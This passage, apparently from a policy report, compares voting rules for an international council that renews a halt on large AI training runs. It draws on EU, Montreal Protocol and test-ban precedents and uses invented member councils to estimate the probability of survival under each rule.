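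In a council with weighted votes, excluding one member can give others a veto. If A is excluded from the five-member council, 60 votes remain, and a 60% threshold requires 36. C, D and E have only 35 together, so B's veto over renewal starts in March instead of July. C also gains a veto in July.

Exclusion also doesn't stop states from protecting one another. France and Germany could each vote on the other's deficit in 2003, and Hungary and Poland could later promise to vote for each other under Article 7. A council could prevent this by excluding every state facing a similar restriction. But a general halt on large training runs restrains all frontier-AI states, and excluding them all would leave the decision to governments that the halt affects much less. Frontier-AI states might accept exclusion in a dispute over one developer's violation, but they would probably refuse to join a council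 that excluded them from votes on a general halt.

### Separate majorities for frontier-AI states and the rest

Another approach is to require a majority within each group, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does. If its parties cannot reach consensus on tightening the limits on a chemical, they can adopt the tighter limits with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

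Suppose the 15-member council has three frontier-AI states, and each renewal needs the votes of at least two of them and at least seven of the other 12 members. The halt then has a 68% chance of surviving all four votes, the same as with the threshold capped at 70%.

Two frontier-AI states can block every renewal without other members' help, whereas under the cap, blocking one takes five refusals from July onward. If only two members are frontier-AI states, a majority of that group requires both, so each has a veto. The council would also need a rule for deciding when a state joins the group, and a state close to the boundary would have a strong interest in how the council applied that rule.

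The council could instead require both majorities to end the halt. Neither the frontier-AI states nor the others could then end it alone. But six states without frontier developers could keep the halt in force indefinitely, even if the other nine members wanted to end it.

### More time after a close vote

In 1994 an enlargement of the EU was about to raise the number of votes needed to block a decision from 23 to 26. Foreign ministers meeting in the Greek city of Ioannina agreed that a decision should be discussed further if its opponents could have blocked it under the old rule but not the new one. This agreement became known as the Ioannina compromise.

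The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009) contains the current version of the Ioannina compromise. It applies when opponents reach at least 55% of the number of states, or of the population, needed for a blocking minority. The Council must then do "all in its power" to find a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time. It takes 13 states to block by number, so eight can demand further talks. Opponents can also demand them if they represent just over 19% of the EU's population, which is slightly more than Germany's share.

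The rule lets opponents delay a decision but not defeat it. In July, three opponents in the 15-member council could invoke it, although blocking would take four. Delaying an ordinary law leaves the existing law in place, but delaying a renewal could let the halt expire, so three states could in effect block it. The EU's version avoids this by leaving legal deadlines unchanged, but the discussion would then have to end before the renewal date.

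A more useful version for an AI council would help the supporters of a halt when they narrowly lose. If a renewal fell one vote short, the halt could continue for 14 days while the council negotiated and voted again. Slightly more than half of the July failures in the 15-member council are by a single vote, so such an extension could often matter. The seven-day extension of the EU's sanctions listings in September 2026 worked in a similar way, though saving the listings also required concessions. The council would also have to limit the number of extensions, or supporters could use them to get around the threshold.

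### Voting more often at the same threshold

A council that wants to review a halt frequently could vote every month and keep the threshold at 60%. If each renewal needs nine votes, the halt has an 89% chance of surviving from January through the July vote. Voting every two months at the same threshold would raise that chance to 94%.

The frequency of votes matters much more when the threshold is high. If every renewal needed 70%, the halt would survive through July 58% of the time with votes every two months, but only 34% with monthly votes.

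Two monthly votes at 60% might distinguish necessary halts from unnecessary ones better than a single vote at 80%. With three permanent refusals and the same assumptions about the evidence as before, the two votes would end a necessary halt 5% of the time, compared with 72% for the single vote. They would let an unnecessary halt continue 0.5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the single vote.

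This result assumes that governments judge the evidence afresh each month. If they repeat their previous votes, the second vote adds nothing. Frequent votes also create more occasions for bargaining and lobbying.

### Narrowing the halt instead of ending it

Under all these rules, a failed vote eventually ends the whole halt. A council could instead decide in advance which parts continue if a renewal misses the higher threshold. For example, renewing the full halt in July might require 12 votes, while keeping a narrower ban on only the largest training runs might require nine.

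If the full halt keeps its original thresholds and the narrower ban needs nine votes at each renewal, the full halt has the same 53% chance of surviving all four votes. There is a further 41% chance that the narrower ban is still in force after July. The council ends up with no restriction in only 6% of cases.

The test-ban treaty similarly treats intrusive measures separately. Inspectors who want to drill need approval from a majority of all council members in a new vote, but the rest of the inspection can continue if that vote fails. According to Acronym, drafts by Australia and Iran would have gone further. Under both, a short first phase would have gone ahead unless a large majority objected, at least when the evidence came from the treaty's own monitoring network. A more intrusive second phase would have needed two-thirds in favor.

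An AI council could use a reverse vote for inspections and reporting, and ordinary renewal votes for the halt on training. If a renewal vote failed, the council could still see which training runs resumed.

If a failed vote narrows the ban instead of ending it, governments have less reason to support the full halt. Some states that would have voted yes to avoid a complete lapse may vote no, so support could fall below 53%. The narrower ban must also cover the dangerous work. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with a smaller training run, a ban on the largest runs could remain in force and achieve very little.

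### Comparing the rules

The table shows how each rule works in the two invented councils after the July threshold takes effect. A "determined majority" is a group of eight of the 15 states that always votes to keep the halt, while the other seven states always vote against it. The last column is a judgment, because no government has yet negotiated a halt of this kind.

| Rule | Can one state end the measure? | Can a determined majority keep it forever? | Would the leading AI states accept it? |
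|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | A or B can; no state can with equal votes | No, 12 states are needed | Probably |
| Cap at 70% | A can; no state can with equal votes | No, 11 are needed | Probably |
| At least two opponents | No | No, 12 are needed | Possibly, if each fears a rival's veto |
| Reverse vote by simple majority | No | Yes | Unlikely without a time limit |
| Excluding restrained states | B or C can if the council excludes A; no state can with equal votes | Not at 80%, unless the council excludes at least five of the seven opponents | For one developer's violation, but not for a general halt |
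| Separate majorities | Only if the frontier group has one or two members | No, at least nine are needed, with a majority of each group | Probably |
| Extra time after a close vote | A or B can after the delay | No, if the council limits extensions | Probably |
| Monthly votes at 60% | No | No, nine are needed | Less likely than a cap at 70% |
| Narrower halt at 60% | A or B can end the full halt, but not the narrower one | No, nine are needed even for the narrower halt | Depends on what the narrower halt covers |

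A 60% threshold offers little reassurance to a government that worries the halt will become permanent, since adding a ninth supporter to eight would be enough to keep it going indefinitely. A fixed end date gives firmer protection, but it ends the halt even if the world still needs it.

Frontier-AI states also want different things from a voting rule. In the five-member council, A might want a veto over renewal but fear that B will use one to restart its own training in July. Requiring at least two opponents to block renewal would deny both states a veto. Whether A would accept that trade would depend on how much it trusted the other three states not to side with B, and on whether the treaty gave it another way out, such as withdrawal on four months' notice.
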